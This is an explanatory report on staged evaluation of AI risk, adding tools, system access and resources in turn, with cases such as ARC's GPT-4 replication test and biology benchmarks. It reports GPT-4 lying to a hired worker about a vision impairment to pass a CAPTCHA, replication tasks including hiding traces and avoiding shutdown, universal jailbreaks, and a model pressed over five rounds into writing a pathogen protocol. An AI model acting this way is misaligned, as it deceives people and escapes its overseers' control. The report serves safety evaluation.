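# Evaluating AI risk in stages, from the model alone to the model with tools, access and resources

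## The model, the system around it, and what it can reach

Developers, government institutes and outside testers assess whether an AI model could cause serious harm, either by helping a person cause it or by acting on its own. They do this mostly by giving the model tasks and scoring the results. Most of these models are large language models, which are networks that learn to continue a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A model's score depends on what it can use during the test. The same model may fail a task when it can only write text, but complete it when it can run code, reach a network, use more computation or ask a person for help. In a staged assessment, testers add these conditions one at a time and test the model after each addition, so that they know which condition changed the result.

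### A sum with and without a code interpreter

Long addition shows the effect in a harmless setting. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked a range of models to add two random numbers of equal length and write only the answer. The numbers ran from 1 to 100 digits, with 100 problems at each length. Every model that had to produce the sum itself got worse as the numbers got longer, and most already made a noticeable share of mistakes at 20 digits. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with Code Execution, which is the same Gemini 2.5 Pro but able to write and run Python programs. It usually computed the sum with a short script, and its accuracy did not fall in the same way.

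Two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of the wrong answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro without code. The model either shifted one number by a few columns before adding, or slipped on a carry where a column came to exactly 9 or 10. These borderline carries also suggest why length matters. If a model gets each one wrong with probability $p$, independently, its chance of getting all $n$ right is $(1-p)^n$. About a fifth of columns produce such a carry, so a 75-digit sum contains about 15. If $p$ were 2% (a figure chosen for illustration), the model would get all 15 right about 74% of the time. The formula fit some models well and others only roughly. Python avoids this problem because it adds whole numbers of any length exactly.

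Gemini with Code Execution still got some sums wrong. Sometimes it did not use the interpreter, and sometimes it ran the script and then miscopied the result.

The models in this experiment date mostly from 2025. *Close enough?* (2026), a more recent study of multiplication errors, describes current commercial models as better at arithmetic but still fallible, and likely to use a tool for larger calculations. So when a chatbot multiplies correctly today, the answer may come from the network itself or from a calculator it used.

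### The agent loop

In this report, a *model* is the trained network itself, which turns input into output. A *system* is the model together with its prompts, its tools, its permissions and the program that runs it. Both halves of the addition experiment used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the system changed. A *tool* is software that the model can call, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a protein-design program. A model cannot execute anything itself, so it needs a *scaffold*, which engineers also call a harness, to pass on its requests and bring back the results.

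*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes in detail the scaffold of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The scaffold first assembles a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools with descriptions, and a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, followed by the user's request. It sends this prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call. A tool call is only text in a fixed format, giving the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. In Bolin's example, the user asks for an architecture diagram in a project's README file, and the model's output includes a call to the shell (the tool for running commands) with a command that prints that file.

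At this point nothing has happened on the user's computer. The scaffold reads the call, runs the command, adds the contents of the file to the end of the prompt and sends it all back to the model. This repeats until the model returns a message instead of a call. Bolin counts everything from the request to that message as one turn, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn.

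Codex resends the conversation history with every request. A model can only take in a limited number of tokens at once, so when the history grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter version. The scaffold's design therefore partly determines what information the model has to work with three hours into a job. This alone could make two systems with the same model and tools perform quite differently on long tasks.

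For a 75-digit sum, the model calls the interpreter once, gets one number back and writes one message to the user. In the remaining failures of Gemini with Code Execution, the model either never wrote the call or had the right number in its prompt and wrote down a different one.

*System access* means the networks, accounts, files and permissions that a model can act on through its tools. The same tool can come with very different access. For example, a shell could run on an empty, disconnected machine or on a company's server with an administrator's password. Bolin's sample list of tools includes a web search with external web access switched off. The Codex sandbox, which limits file and network use, covers the shell that comes with Codex but not the tools a user connects from other suppliers, which have to enforce their own limits.

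*External resources* are the people, money, materials and laboratories outside the software. A model with a protein-design program can produce a sequence, but somebody with equipment has to make the protein. Tools, access and external resources together are a system's *affordances*, its means of acting on the world. The assessment starts with a model that has none of these, and later stages add tools, then access, then external resources.

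### Why a tool adds something the model lacked

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) prove that a model can do strictly more with a tool than without one. They compare a model that can only write text with the same model plus a tool that always returns the same output for the same input. The model with the tool can write anything the text-only model can, by never calling the tool. To show that it can also do more, they take a task whose answer is the output of a random function, a string of $m$ bits. A model that can call the function gets the answer, while one that cannot must guess and succeeds with probability $2^{-m}$, which is negligible for a 256-bit string.

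Unlike random functions, real functions follow a fixed procedure. A model could in principle work through SHA-256, a standard function for computing digital fingerprints of data, in writing. Lin and Xu's second argument covers such functions, and it matters more in practice. A Python loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write, and one that checks ten billion takes no more. Writing out each check in words takes tokens in proportion to the number of checks, so a large enough problem will exceed any fixed token budget.

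The argument that nothing is lost when a model gains a tool shows only that the model could still produce any text-only answer with some probability above zero. It could produce a particular correct answer less often than before, for instance because it keeps calling a tool that does not help. A tool widens the range of what is possible, but whether it raises the score on a given test has to be measured.

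### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

If a model fails at a task today but succeeds tomorrow with a new tool, it is unclear whether it was capable of the task all along. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, written by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues for Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems, and published in November 2023, addresses this by distinguishing three kinds of capability. The paper defines "system" more narrowly than the definition above, including only the model, its prompts and any database it retrieves text from. It counts tools as affordances.

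*Absolute capabilities* are everything a system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances. A chatbot in cold storage, not loaded onto any computer, still has the absolute capability to chat. *Contextual capabilities* are what the system could do right now, with the affordances it has. The stored chatbot has no contextual capabilities, and a system that is able to browse the web is not contextually capable of browsing while it has no internet connection. *Reachable capabilities* are what the system could do with its present affordances plus any others it could obtain for itself. Sharkey and colleagues suppose that GPT-4 cannot add two six-digit numbers by itself. With a web browser, it could find an online calculator and add them there, so six-digit addition is a reachable capability.

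The relation between the three is easier to see in symbols, which Sharkey and colleagues do not use. Write $C(s,F)$ for the set of things that system $s$ can do with affordances $F$, its contextual capabilities. Then

$$R(s,F)=\bigcup_{F' \text{ obtainable from } F} C(s,F'), \qquad A(s)=\bigcup_{\text{all } F'} C(s,F')$$

are its reachable and absolute capabilities, with $F$ itself counting as obtainable. Contextual capabilities sit inside reachable ones, and reachable ones inside absolute ones. A new tool changes $F$, and so can enlarge $C$ and $R$. It cannot enlarge $A$, because $A$ already covers every tool there could be, this one included. That new affordances leave absolute capabilities constant is thus a consequence of the definition and not a discovery about AI. It is still a useful way to speak, because it separates what training does from what deployment does. During training on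 a fixed body of text, a system can do nothing except predict the next batch of that text, yet its absolute capabilities may be growing the whole time.

The line between contextual and reachable capabilities is not sharp. A system with a browser can open an online calculator in two clicks, so one could just as well say it already has one. The reachable category matters most when the steps are harder. Sharkey and colleagues describe a dangerous system that can interact with the world only through a terminal where researchers talk to it. Its contextual capabilities are very limited. But if it is good enough at manipulating people, it may persuade the researchers to give it internet access, in which case its reachable capabilities were large from the start. A list of the tools it had been given would not show those capabilities.

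Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge that changing a system's prompt changes its absolute capabilities in their scheme, because models learn from what is in the prompt. Their example is a model with no skill in attacking computers, which may pick some up from the documentation for hacking software. Bolin's account of Codex shows that a model finds out about its tools by reading descriptions of them in its prompt. A new tool therefore usually comes with new text, so adding an affordance is in practice not fully separate from changing the system. This hardly matters for a calculator described in one line, but it might matter a lot for an attack program with a long manual. A tester who adds the program and the manual together will not know which one changed what the system can do.

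Absolute capabilities are also impossible to measure in full. Sharkey and colleagues point out that behavioural tests can show that a system has a given absolute capability but can never conclusively show that it doesn't. An untried prompt or tool might still bring it out. And if "any hypothetical set of affordances" is taken literally, it includes a staff of expert hackers who do the job on request, which would make almost everything an absolute capability of almost every system. Testers can measure $C(s,F)$ only for an $F$ that they have chosen and written down.

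### "What can this model do?"

We therefore can't say what a model can do until somebody states its affordances, meaning the tools, access and resources it has. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro can usually add 75-digit numbers with an interpreter, but does so much less reliably without one.

Even when testing a model without tools, evaluators must write the prompt and decide whether the model may reason in writing before it answers. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports that frontier models, the most advanced available, cannot do five-digit multiplication when they have to answer without written reasoning. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports that frontier models score above 50% on multiplication through eight digits and fail at 15. Written reasoning is the most likely reason for the gap, though differences in the models and problems may account for part of it.

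Which affordances to allow depends on what the tester wants to know. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study of how models solve puzzles, deliberately barred tools because it aimed to examine how models reason, and a correct answer from a program would reveal nothing about that. This is sound for a study of reasoning, but somebody assessing risk usually wants to know what the system can do, whatever method it uses. If a system breaks into a hospital's network, it makes no difference to the hospital whether the model understood the attack or just ran a script.

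The same work also argues that a model that cannot reliably carry out a sequence of steps by itself should not be expected to coordinate tools for harder problems. This would matter for risk if it were true, but the addition results count against it, at least for simple tools. Gemini 2.5 Pro is unreliable at carrying digits but quite good at writing a line of Python that does the addition. However, its remaining errors, which are skipped tool calls and miscopied results, are failures of the kind of coordination the argument is about.

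The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines "model" in a way that takes account of tools. The code is voluntary, and independent experts prepared it to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act, according to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The glossary of its *Safety & Security Chapter*, in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, treats versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model, along with versions that differ in fine-tuning (further training for a purpose) or in safeguards. In the context of risk, "model" generally means all the versions that together make up the risk, so a developer could not describe the model's risk by describing only the version without tools. When the chapter compares one model with another, the word means a single version. The chapter's appendix lists the ability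 to use tools as a capability, and lists access to tools separately, among affordances and other sources of risk such as computing power and physical systems.

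## Asking the questions in order

In a staged assessment, evaluators ask whether a model can cause a particular harm unaided, then with tools, then with system access, and finally with external resources.

Suppose the danger is that a model helps somebody steal customer records from a company's network. At the unaided stage, the model has no tools and can only write. Testers might show it server software and ask it to find the flaw and write an attack. At the tools stage, it gets a scaffold and a shell on a disconnected machine, so it can run its attack against a copy of the software, read the error and try again. At the system access stage, testers connect it to an imitation of the company's network with a few accounts and passwords, and it has to find the records and copy them out. At the external resources stage, it also has money to rent servers, or a person who will phone the company's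 help desk. Testers have to choose a compute budget (how much computing the model may spend on one task) at every stage, so the budget isn't a stage itself.

The stage at which the answer first becomes yes shows the developer who could cause the harm. If the model writes a working attack unaided, anyone who can chat with it can get one, so the developer needs safeguards before giving anybody access. If it needs tools, leaving them out of the product helps only as long as users can't attach their own, and shells and interpreters are free. If it needs system access, somebody can restrict its permissions, for example by cutting the network connection or requiring human approval for certain commands. If it needs external resources, the danger depends on who has the money, staff or laboratory, and some of the most useful controls are outside AI, for instance with suppliers.

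If the answer at one stage is no, the assessment moves to the next. A no ends the assessment only at the last stage, and that final no covers only the resources the testers supplied.

No published standard sets out exactly these four stages. The sequence combines Sharkey and colleagues' idea of affordances with two schemes that order tests by cost and depth, one from an industry body and one from a government institute. *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the safety chapter of the European code of practice, supports a similar approach. Its signatories recognise that a risk assessment should include what they can reasonably foresee about the system's architecture, other software that might incorporate the model, and the computing available when it runs.

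### Why a yes carries upward and a no does not

As with $C(s,F)$ earlier, let $C(m,A)$ be the tasks that model $m$ can do with affordances $A$. Suppose that $B$ contains everything in $A$ and something more, say a shell. If the model can ignore the shell at no cost, it can still do whatever it did before:

$$A\subseteq B \;\Rightarrow\; C(m,A)\subseteq C(m,B).$$

So a yes at one stage implies a yes at every later stage. A model that can find the flaw unaided can also find it with a shell, a network connection and a hired expert. A no also implies a no at every earlier stage, because a model that fails with everything in $B$ would also have failed with less. But a no doesn't settle the later stages, because a task missing from $C(m,A)$ may still be in $C(m,B)$. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro did 75-digit sums much more reliably with an interpreter.

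The weak point is the condition that the model can ignore its tools at no cost. Tools can distract a model, and scores do sometimes fall when testers add them. However, somebody who wants to misuse a model need not switch on everything they have. What matters for risk is what the model can do with some selection from $B$:

$$C^{*}(m,B)=\bigcup_{A\subseteq B} C(m,A).$$

This set cannot shrink as $B$ grows, since every selection from a smaller set is still available in a larger one. An evaluator can therefore make the argument hold by testing several configurations and keeping the best result. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model solves 40% of a set of problems unaided, 35% with a search engine, 60% with an interpreter and 55% with both. Its result for the tools stage is 60%, even though it scored 55% with both tools.

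The best result over the configurations tested is only a lower bound on what the model can do. Five tools allow $2^5 = 32$ selections, each of which can be combined with any number of prompts and scaffolds, so testers try only a small part of what is possible. *Elicitation* is the work of bringing out the most a model can do before recording its score. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tries different prompts and settings, further training, scaffolds and ways around the model's safeguards, but according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, it is still far from being able to claim that it is near the ceiling a well-motivated actor might reach. OpenAI seems to hold a similar view of its own tests. The AI Lab Watch newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that the company's framework treats any one-time elicitation as a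 lower bound.

METR (2024), an organisation that tests AI systems, proposes a shortcut in its guidelines on elicitation. The evaluator does some basic elicitation, then sorts the remaining failures by how easily somebody could fix them. This gives an idea of what the model could do with moderate elicitation effort, without the evaluator having to do all of it. In the break-in example, a run that failed because of a badly formatted command would be much weaker evidence that the model can't break in than a run in which the model never understood the flaw.

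Taking the best of several results can also overstate capability. Scores vary by chance, so the highest of ten is probably a lucky one. UK AISI warns that elicitation overstates capability when testers tune a system on the same tasks they later score, and it keeps the two sets of tasks separate. A result is a lower bound on capability only if it holds up on new tasks.

### When a no can end the testing

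The argument above concerns one task at a time, which is hard to apply at the unaided stage because a model that can only write cannot enter a network and copy out records. Testers ask it about parts of the job instead. If the model can explain a flaw unaided, it can also explain that flaw at later stages, but this doesn't show that it can do the rest of the job. Strictly, a failure doesn't show what the model can or can't do with tools. Testers rarely have time to run every stage on every model, though, so in practice they let a failure at this quick first stage end the testing.

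Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, sets out when this is sound. He starts from what he calls a *limit eval*, the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For weapons, it might be whether a model can coach an amateur from start to finish through a harmless task that is about as hard as making a chemical or biological weapon. Such a test is slow and expensive. A developer can use a cheaper one instead, provided that passing it is a prerequisite for passing the limit eval. If $t$ is the limit eval and $q$ the cheap unaided test, the developer needs

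$$t\in C^{*}(m,B)\;\Rightarrow\; q\in C(m,\varnothing),$$

where $\varnothing$ means no affordances at all. If this holds, a model that fails $q$ would fail $t$ too.

Tools make it hard to identify abilities that a model must have on its own to do a task. Adding long numbers without tools seems necessary for any job that involves long sums, but it isn't once the model has a code interpreter. Nor does the model need to know a laboratory procedure by heart if it can search the literature. Better candidates are abilities that no available tool supplies, such as noticing that a plan has failed and making another, but it is difficult to show that no tool or helper could supply them.

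Karnofsky also points out that easy tests are reassuring only while models fail them. A model that can't answer questions about chemical weapons is almost certainly far from being able to coach an amateur through making one. Once a model can answer them, the test no longer shows whether it is dangerous, because answering questions is much easier than coaching an amateur.

Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments*, published in April 2025 by an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three types of assessment:

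- A *relative capability assessment* compares a new model with one that the developer already considers safe, mostly using automated benchmarks. It takes days. If the new model is consistently weaker, the testing can stop there.
- A *bottleneck assessment* looks for a particular skill that experts believe stands between people and the harm, such as guiding novices through laboratory protocols. It takes from a few days to a couple of weeks. If the model lacks the skill, the developer can treat the risk as low. If the model gets past every bottleneck that the experts identified, the developer may add safeguards as a precaution or test further.
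- A *threat simulation assessment* imitates a large part of the harmful project from end to end. Novices might carry out a safe version of the main steps, some with the model and some without. The difference between the two groups is the model's *uplift*, meaning how much better people do with it than with the resources they already had.

In the Frontier Model Forum's scheme, a yes leads to more testing and a no ends it, which is the reverse of the four stages. The order differs because the Forum's assessment types vary in how much of the harm they imitate, while the stages vary in the tools, access and resources the model has. A developer could run a bottleneck assessment at any stage, and the answer would depend on the stage. The Forum notes that a model with internet access will perform differently on the same bottleneck assessment, and that a model may fail with today's tools but pass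 with tools released later. A no from a bottleneck assessment without tools therefore has the weakness expected from the $C(m,A)$ argument.

The Forum lists two other ways such a no can mislead. First, the experts may have chosen the wrong bottleneck. For example, a model that fails to devise novel biological threats might still help with a weapon in ways that nobody tested. Second, an attacker might combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, when neither could get past the bottleneck alone. In the terms used here, the second model is a tool for the first, and testing each model alone leaves that tool out.

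UK AISI orders its tests by effort. The light tier uses automated tests and takes a few days. If the results suggest a relevant improvement on the best earlier models, the institute moves to the standard tier, which involves one to two weeks of manual elicitation with some *red teaming*, in which experts probe the model much as an attacker would. Large jumps in capability or worrying standard-tier results lead to the elevated tier, which takes several weeks and can include uplift studies. UK AISI describes the tiers as work in progress and says it is an open scientific question how far results from one tier can substitute for those from a higher tier. It mentions false negatives in the lower tiers as one possible problem.

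A test in the light tier can still belong to the tools stage. UK AISI, for example, counts agent evaluations as automated tests. It gives the model a scaffold and tools and has it look for a "flag", a piece of text hidden on a target computer, so that a program can score the result without an expert.

Other published gates work in a similar way. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* lets models below certain benchmark scores skip the fuller measures. It calls simple benchmarks only an approximate proxy for risky capabilities, so it sets the scores conservatively. It also requires a check that the model was trained on no more biological data than a typical language model, since a specialised model could be weak in general and still dangerous in biology. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes a looser arrangement, with a growing set of automated "scalable evaluations" that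 can keep up with frequent model updates, alongside "deep dives" by experts.

### What a gate saves and what it misses

A hypothetical example shows the trade-off. Out of 100 models, 10 are dangerous when they have full resources. Testing a model unaided takes 1 unit of effort. A full test takes 50 and, for simplicity, is always correct. Every model takes the unaided test, and those it flags also take the full test. A strict threshold flags only high scorers, while a loose one also flags models that look moderately capable.

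| | Dangerous models flagged | Harmless models flagged | Cost of cheap tests | Cost of full tests | Total cost | Dangerous models missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict gate | 7 of 10 | 9 of 90 | 100 | 800 | 900 | 3 |
| Loose gate | 9 of 10 | 30 of 90 | 100 | 1,950 | 2,050 | 1 |
| Full test for all | – | – | 0 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 0 |

A no at either gate makes it less likely that a model is dangerous but is far from proving it safe. The strict gate leaves 84 models unflagged, and 3 of them are dangerous, so a no at this gate lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 3.6%. A no at the loose gate lowers it to 1 in 61, or about 1.6%.

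Moving from the strict gate to the loose one costs 1,150 units and catches two more dangerous models, or 575 units for each. Giving every model the full test costs another 2,950 units and catches the last one. The strict gate is therefore cheapest if a missed dangerous model does less than 575 units of damage on average, the loose gate is cheapest between 575 and 2,950, and testing every model fully is cheapest above that.

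A gate would be hard to justify on cost alone for the dangers Karnofsky looks for, which are threats with a nontrivial likelihood of doing more than $100 billion in damage. If a unit is $10,000, a full test costs $500,000 and catching the last dangerous model costs $29.5 million. If releasing that model unnoticed carried even a one in a thousand chance of a $100 billion catastrophe, the expected loss would be $100 million. The better argument for gates is that time and people are scarce. UK AISI says studies with human participants are too slow and demanding to cover every capability of concern, and the Frontier Model Forum doubts that threat simulations are feasible for every model.

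The example also probably makes gates look more reliable than they would be in practice. The three models that the strict gate misses look weak unaided but are dangerous with full resources, so they are probably the ones that gain most from tools and help. If a new scaffold improved a whole generation of models, a gate that worked well on the previous generation could miss most of the new generation's dangerous models.

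### Starting at the bottom or at the top

Testing the model alone first gives results early. For instance, developers can measure how well a half-trained model predicts scientific text long before it is useful as an agent. The Frontier Model Forum calls measurements like this leading indicators, and suggests that an unusual jump should prompt a closer look before training ends. Results from the model alone may also help testers decide whether it's safe to continue. The Forum warns that a model with autonomous capabilities might take unanticipated actions even in a controlled setting, so it makes sense to know something about a model before connecting it to a network.

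Testers who start with the unaided model also learn which addition let it succeed. If the model fails without a shell and succeeds with one, the shell made the difference. The cause is harder to identify when two additions work only together. Suppose a break-in requires both a network connection and money for a rented server. A tester who adds the network first will see no change, then a success when the money is added, and may conclude that only the money mattered. If the order is reversed, the tester may conclude the same about the network. The tester has to try each addition without the other to learn that both are needed.

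The model is usually tested unaided first to reduce costs. But a no at this stage doesn't rule out danger at later stages, so strictly, a tester would still have to give the full test to every model found harmless unaided, which brings the total for each to 51 units instead of 50. The only valid saving is on models found dangerous unaided, which can skip the full test because they are also dangerous at the later stages. The rest of the savings from the gates in the table come from treating a no as final when it isn't.

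Starting with the strongest configuration means a harmless model needs only one test, because a model that can't cause harm there can't cause it in any weaker configuration either. This saves many tests if most models are harmless, as 90 of the 100 were in the example. If a model can cause harm, the tester can then take affordances away one at a time until it no longer can.

A negative result from the strongest configuration is also the hardest to trust, because there are more configurations to try and more parts that can break. A scaffold that mishandles a login, for example, will produce a negative result that has little to do with the model. The Frontier Model Forum advises caution with negative results from threat simulations, because they may reflect the design of the experiment or too small a sample. It is also unclear what the strongest configuration is, since a tester can always add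 more money or a better expert. And because tools can distract the model, a single test with all of them switched on may not show the best result it can get from that set of tools.

The best order depends mostly on what the tester has to decide. Unaided tests are good for following a trend across many models and for catching a jump early. But if a developer is deciding whether to release a model that may be close to a *threshold* (a level of capability, fixed in advance, at which the developer must add safeguards or stop), it needs a negative result from a well-elicited test in which the model has close to the full set of tools, access and resources. No number of failed unaided tests can replace that result. The Forum presents its sequence as a conceptual framework and expects developers to run different types of assessment in parallel. Automated agent tests like UK AISI's are a reasonable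 compromise for many models, because they include tools from the start and still cost little.

Either way, a "no" holds only for a limited time. UK AISI would ideally retest when a developer links new tools to a model, gives it a longer context or lets users fine-tune it. It would also retest when somebody else releases a better agent framework, which makes $B$ grow even though the developer has changed nothing.

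### GPT-4 in 2023

One of the best-known early tests started close to the last stage. Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation, early access to test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources without human direction. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which accompanies the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), describes the test.

ARC put the model in a simple loop that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. It then investigated whether this program, running on a cloud server with a little money and an account for a language model service, could make more money, set up copies of itself and make itself harder to shut down. The tasks included phishing a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server, hiding its traces on the current server, and hiring people through TaskRabbit,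 a website for odd jobs. Code execution is a tool, the cloud server is system access, and the money and workers are external resources, so ARC tested the last three stages more or less together.

ARC found GPT-4 "ineffective" at the whole task. A reliable negative result with these affordances would also have covered weaker systems, such as the same model with a shell but no money. OpenAI acknowledged that this result was not reliable. ARC could not fine-tune the model, and it never had the version that OpenAI eventually released, which could take in longer texts and in some cases solved problems better. In the notation above, ARC had a preliminary result for $C(m,A)$, but OpenAI released a different $m$. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to fine-tune and test the final version before anyone could judge the risk reliably.

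Testing a model together with its tools, access and resources also doesn't show why it failed. The model might have lacked money, time, a better scaffold or the ability to plan. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which looks back at the episode, reports that GPT-4 was prone to making things up and that its complex plans often failed as it carried them out. If so, a larger budget would probably not have helped much, though ARC would have had to vary the budget to be sure.

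In a step of the test that became famous, GPT-4 needed to get past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs, and asked a TaskRabbit worker to solve it. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. Prompted to reason out loud, the model wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker supplied the answer. The model got past the obstacle by using an external resource, a hired person. But *AI Finds A Way* notes that ARC's full report shows heavy human scaffolding behind the result, so the episode is poor evidence that GPT-4 could have managed the exchange by itself.

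Another test in the same system card comes closer to adding one affordance at a time. A red teamer gave GPT-4 five tools, including a literature search, a chemical synthesis planner and a check of whether a compound was for sale. The task was to find a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug, which served as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous substance. The system succeeded by chaining the tools together. The red teamer then tried to buy one of the proposed chemicals, and the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address. The package nevertheless arrived at the red teamer's home, and OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognised an academic customer or made a mistake. The result was therefore clear at the tools stage but ambiguous at the next step, which depended on a supplier.

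ARC's evaluation team later became METR. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), used the term *autonomous replication and adaptation* for the combined ability to gain resources, make copies of oneself and adapt to new obstacles. The following year, OpenAI tested its next major model, GPT-4o, for the same ability but divided the job into smaller pieces. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), one task was to load an open-source language model using an account on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Others were simplified versions that gave hints or covered only one part of a task. With suitable tools, GPT-4o completed none of the replication tasks in 100 trials, although it completed some of the steps.

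Zero out of 100 is stronger evidence of inability than "ineffective", but it doesn't rule out a low success rate. If the trials were independent and equally hard, a model with a true success rate of 3% would still fail all 100 about 5% of the time. The partial results help explain the failure. On OpenAI's coding interview for research staff, GPT-4o solved 95% of the problems at least once when it had 100 attempts at each. On a selection of METR's machine learning engineering tasks, it succeeded in none of 10 trials. It could write short programs, at least given many tries, so it more likely struggled to carry out a long series of steps reliably.

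## What the model can do without tools

A model without tools can only produce text, so testers ask it about parts of a dangerous project and grade its answers. Many published tests cover biology and chemistry, where the model would advise the people doing the physical work.

### Multiple-choice questions

The simplest tests are multiple-choice questions, scored by how many the model gets right. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the company's flagship model, describes 60 four-option questions that OpenAI wrote with an outside partner, Gryphon Scientific. They cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. Some require information a person could otherwise get only by tracking down a paper's authors, and others concern problems known only to people who have tried the procedure. The test therefore represents the situation of an attacker who has read the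 literature but has nobody to ask.

Random guessing gets a quarter of those questions right, but almost none on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) from SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. VCT's questions represent what a person working with a virus might ask when they can't tell why an experiment has failed. Each of the 322 questions describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model gets credit only if it picks all the true statements and no false ones. If at least one statement is true, there are $2^4-1=15$ possible answers with four statements and 1,023 with ten.

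### Written answers and whole protocols

An attacker with a real problem has no list of options, so OpenAI removed the options from 108 multiple-choice questions in ProtocolQA, a dataset by the research organisation FutureHouse. Each question gives a published laboratory procedure with a serious error inserted, describes the result of following it, and asks how to fix the procedure. The model has to write a short answer.

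Published procedures may be in a model's training data, so OpenAI also made a question set called TroubleshootingBench from procedures that are not online. Scientists with PhDs wrote down 52 procedures they had used themselves, and changed several steps in any that came from a publication. They then wrote three questions about each procedure. Each question describes a mistake in carrying out the procedure and the failure that followed.

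The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, describes two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Some of the questions are about troubleshooting, and a group of language models grades the answers to those. In a separate test, the model receives a photograph and a request for help written as if by a novice, who might need to identify colonies in a petri dish or deal with contamination.

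The institute also asks models to write complete *protocols* (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for biological procedures with both legitimate and harmful uses. This task simulates the needs of an amateur who requires the entire method, not just help with one problem. Two grading models score each protocol on a 10-point scale. A score below five means at least one essential component is missing, so the procedure would fail however good the rest was. The institute then had some of the protocols tested in a laboratory to check that the scores matched what works in practice. Models first wrote feasible protocols in late 2024.

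Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same trained network with different safeguards. It reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above the 0.80 that Anthropic considers notable. Anthropic runs these as agent tasks, so the scores don't show what the model can do unaided.

### When a refusal looks like inability

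Developers train models to refuse dangerous questions, and a simple marking scheme counts a refusal as a wrong answer. GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of the 60 Gryphon questions correctly (63.33%), well below OpenAI's expert baseline of 80%. It refused another 16 or gave only a safe partial answer. When OpenAI counted those 16 as correct, the score rose to 90%.

With $c$ correct answers, $w$ wrong ones and $r$ refusals, there are three reasonable scores:

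$$\underbrace{\frac{c}{c+w+r}}_{\text{refusals count as wrong}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\frac{c}{c+w}}_{\text{refusals dropped}}\;\le\;\underbrace{\frac{c+r}{c+w+r}}_{\text{refusals count as right}}$$

For Astra these come to 63%, 86% and 90%, so whether the model beats the experts depends on how the tester treats refusals. SecureBio, which also tested Astra, drops refused questions. This assumes the model would have done equally well on them, which is uncertain because they are probably the most dangerous questions and could also be the hardest. OpenAI counts refusals as correct to get a conservative upper bound, but a model that refused everything would then score 100%. OpenAI notes that Astra refuses more than earlier models, and attributes the large jumps in some of its scores mostly to safety training rather than new capabilities.

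A better solution is to test a *helpful-only* version, which the developer has not trained to refuse. Anthropic took several of its biology scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot of Mythos 5.1 for this reason. These scores matter for the released model too, because refusals can fail. The UK AI Security Institute has found universal jailbreaks in every system it has tested. These are attacks that get around the safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. The answers it obtained with them were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

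Helpful-only versions can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic's still refused occasionally, and a helpful-only version may be weaker in other ways because it is a different version of the model. On OpenAI's test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, the helpful-only version of Astra scored 0.35 and the ordinary version scored 0.40. OpenAI reports the higher score, which seems right if the aim is to find the most the model can do.

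### Knowledge and willingness in FUSE

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 12 commercial models from the Claude, GPT, DeepSeek and Kimi families on chemistry and biology, without tools. They measured what the models know separately from whether the models will help. Their imagined attacker has a general scientific education but no expertise in the field and no laboratory.

For knowledge, they used 3,773 four-choice questions. They gave each question $i$ a difficulty $b_i$, based on how many of the models got it right, and then estimated each model's ability $\theta$ from

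$$P(\text{correct})=0.25+\frac{0.75}{1+e^{-(\theta-b_i)}}.$$

The 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. A model whose ability equals the question's difficulty answers correctly 62.5% of the time.

The resistance test used 298 five-round scenarios in which another model pressed for help and adapted to the replies. A judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored each conversation out of 100. The final test used 200 open-ended questions and measured how often each model failed to comply. The judge scored how usable the remaining answers would be to somebody planning harm.

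Knowledge scores did not reliably predict resistance. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 had almost identical knowledge scores, but scored 89.9 and 60.2 for resistance. When they did comply, more resistant models gave answers no less usable than those of other models. In one scenario, DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused the opening request in 20 characters, but by the fifth round it had written a complete protocol for detecting a pathogen's surface protein, an ability that a test ending at the first reply would have missed.

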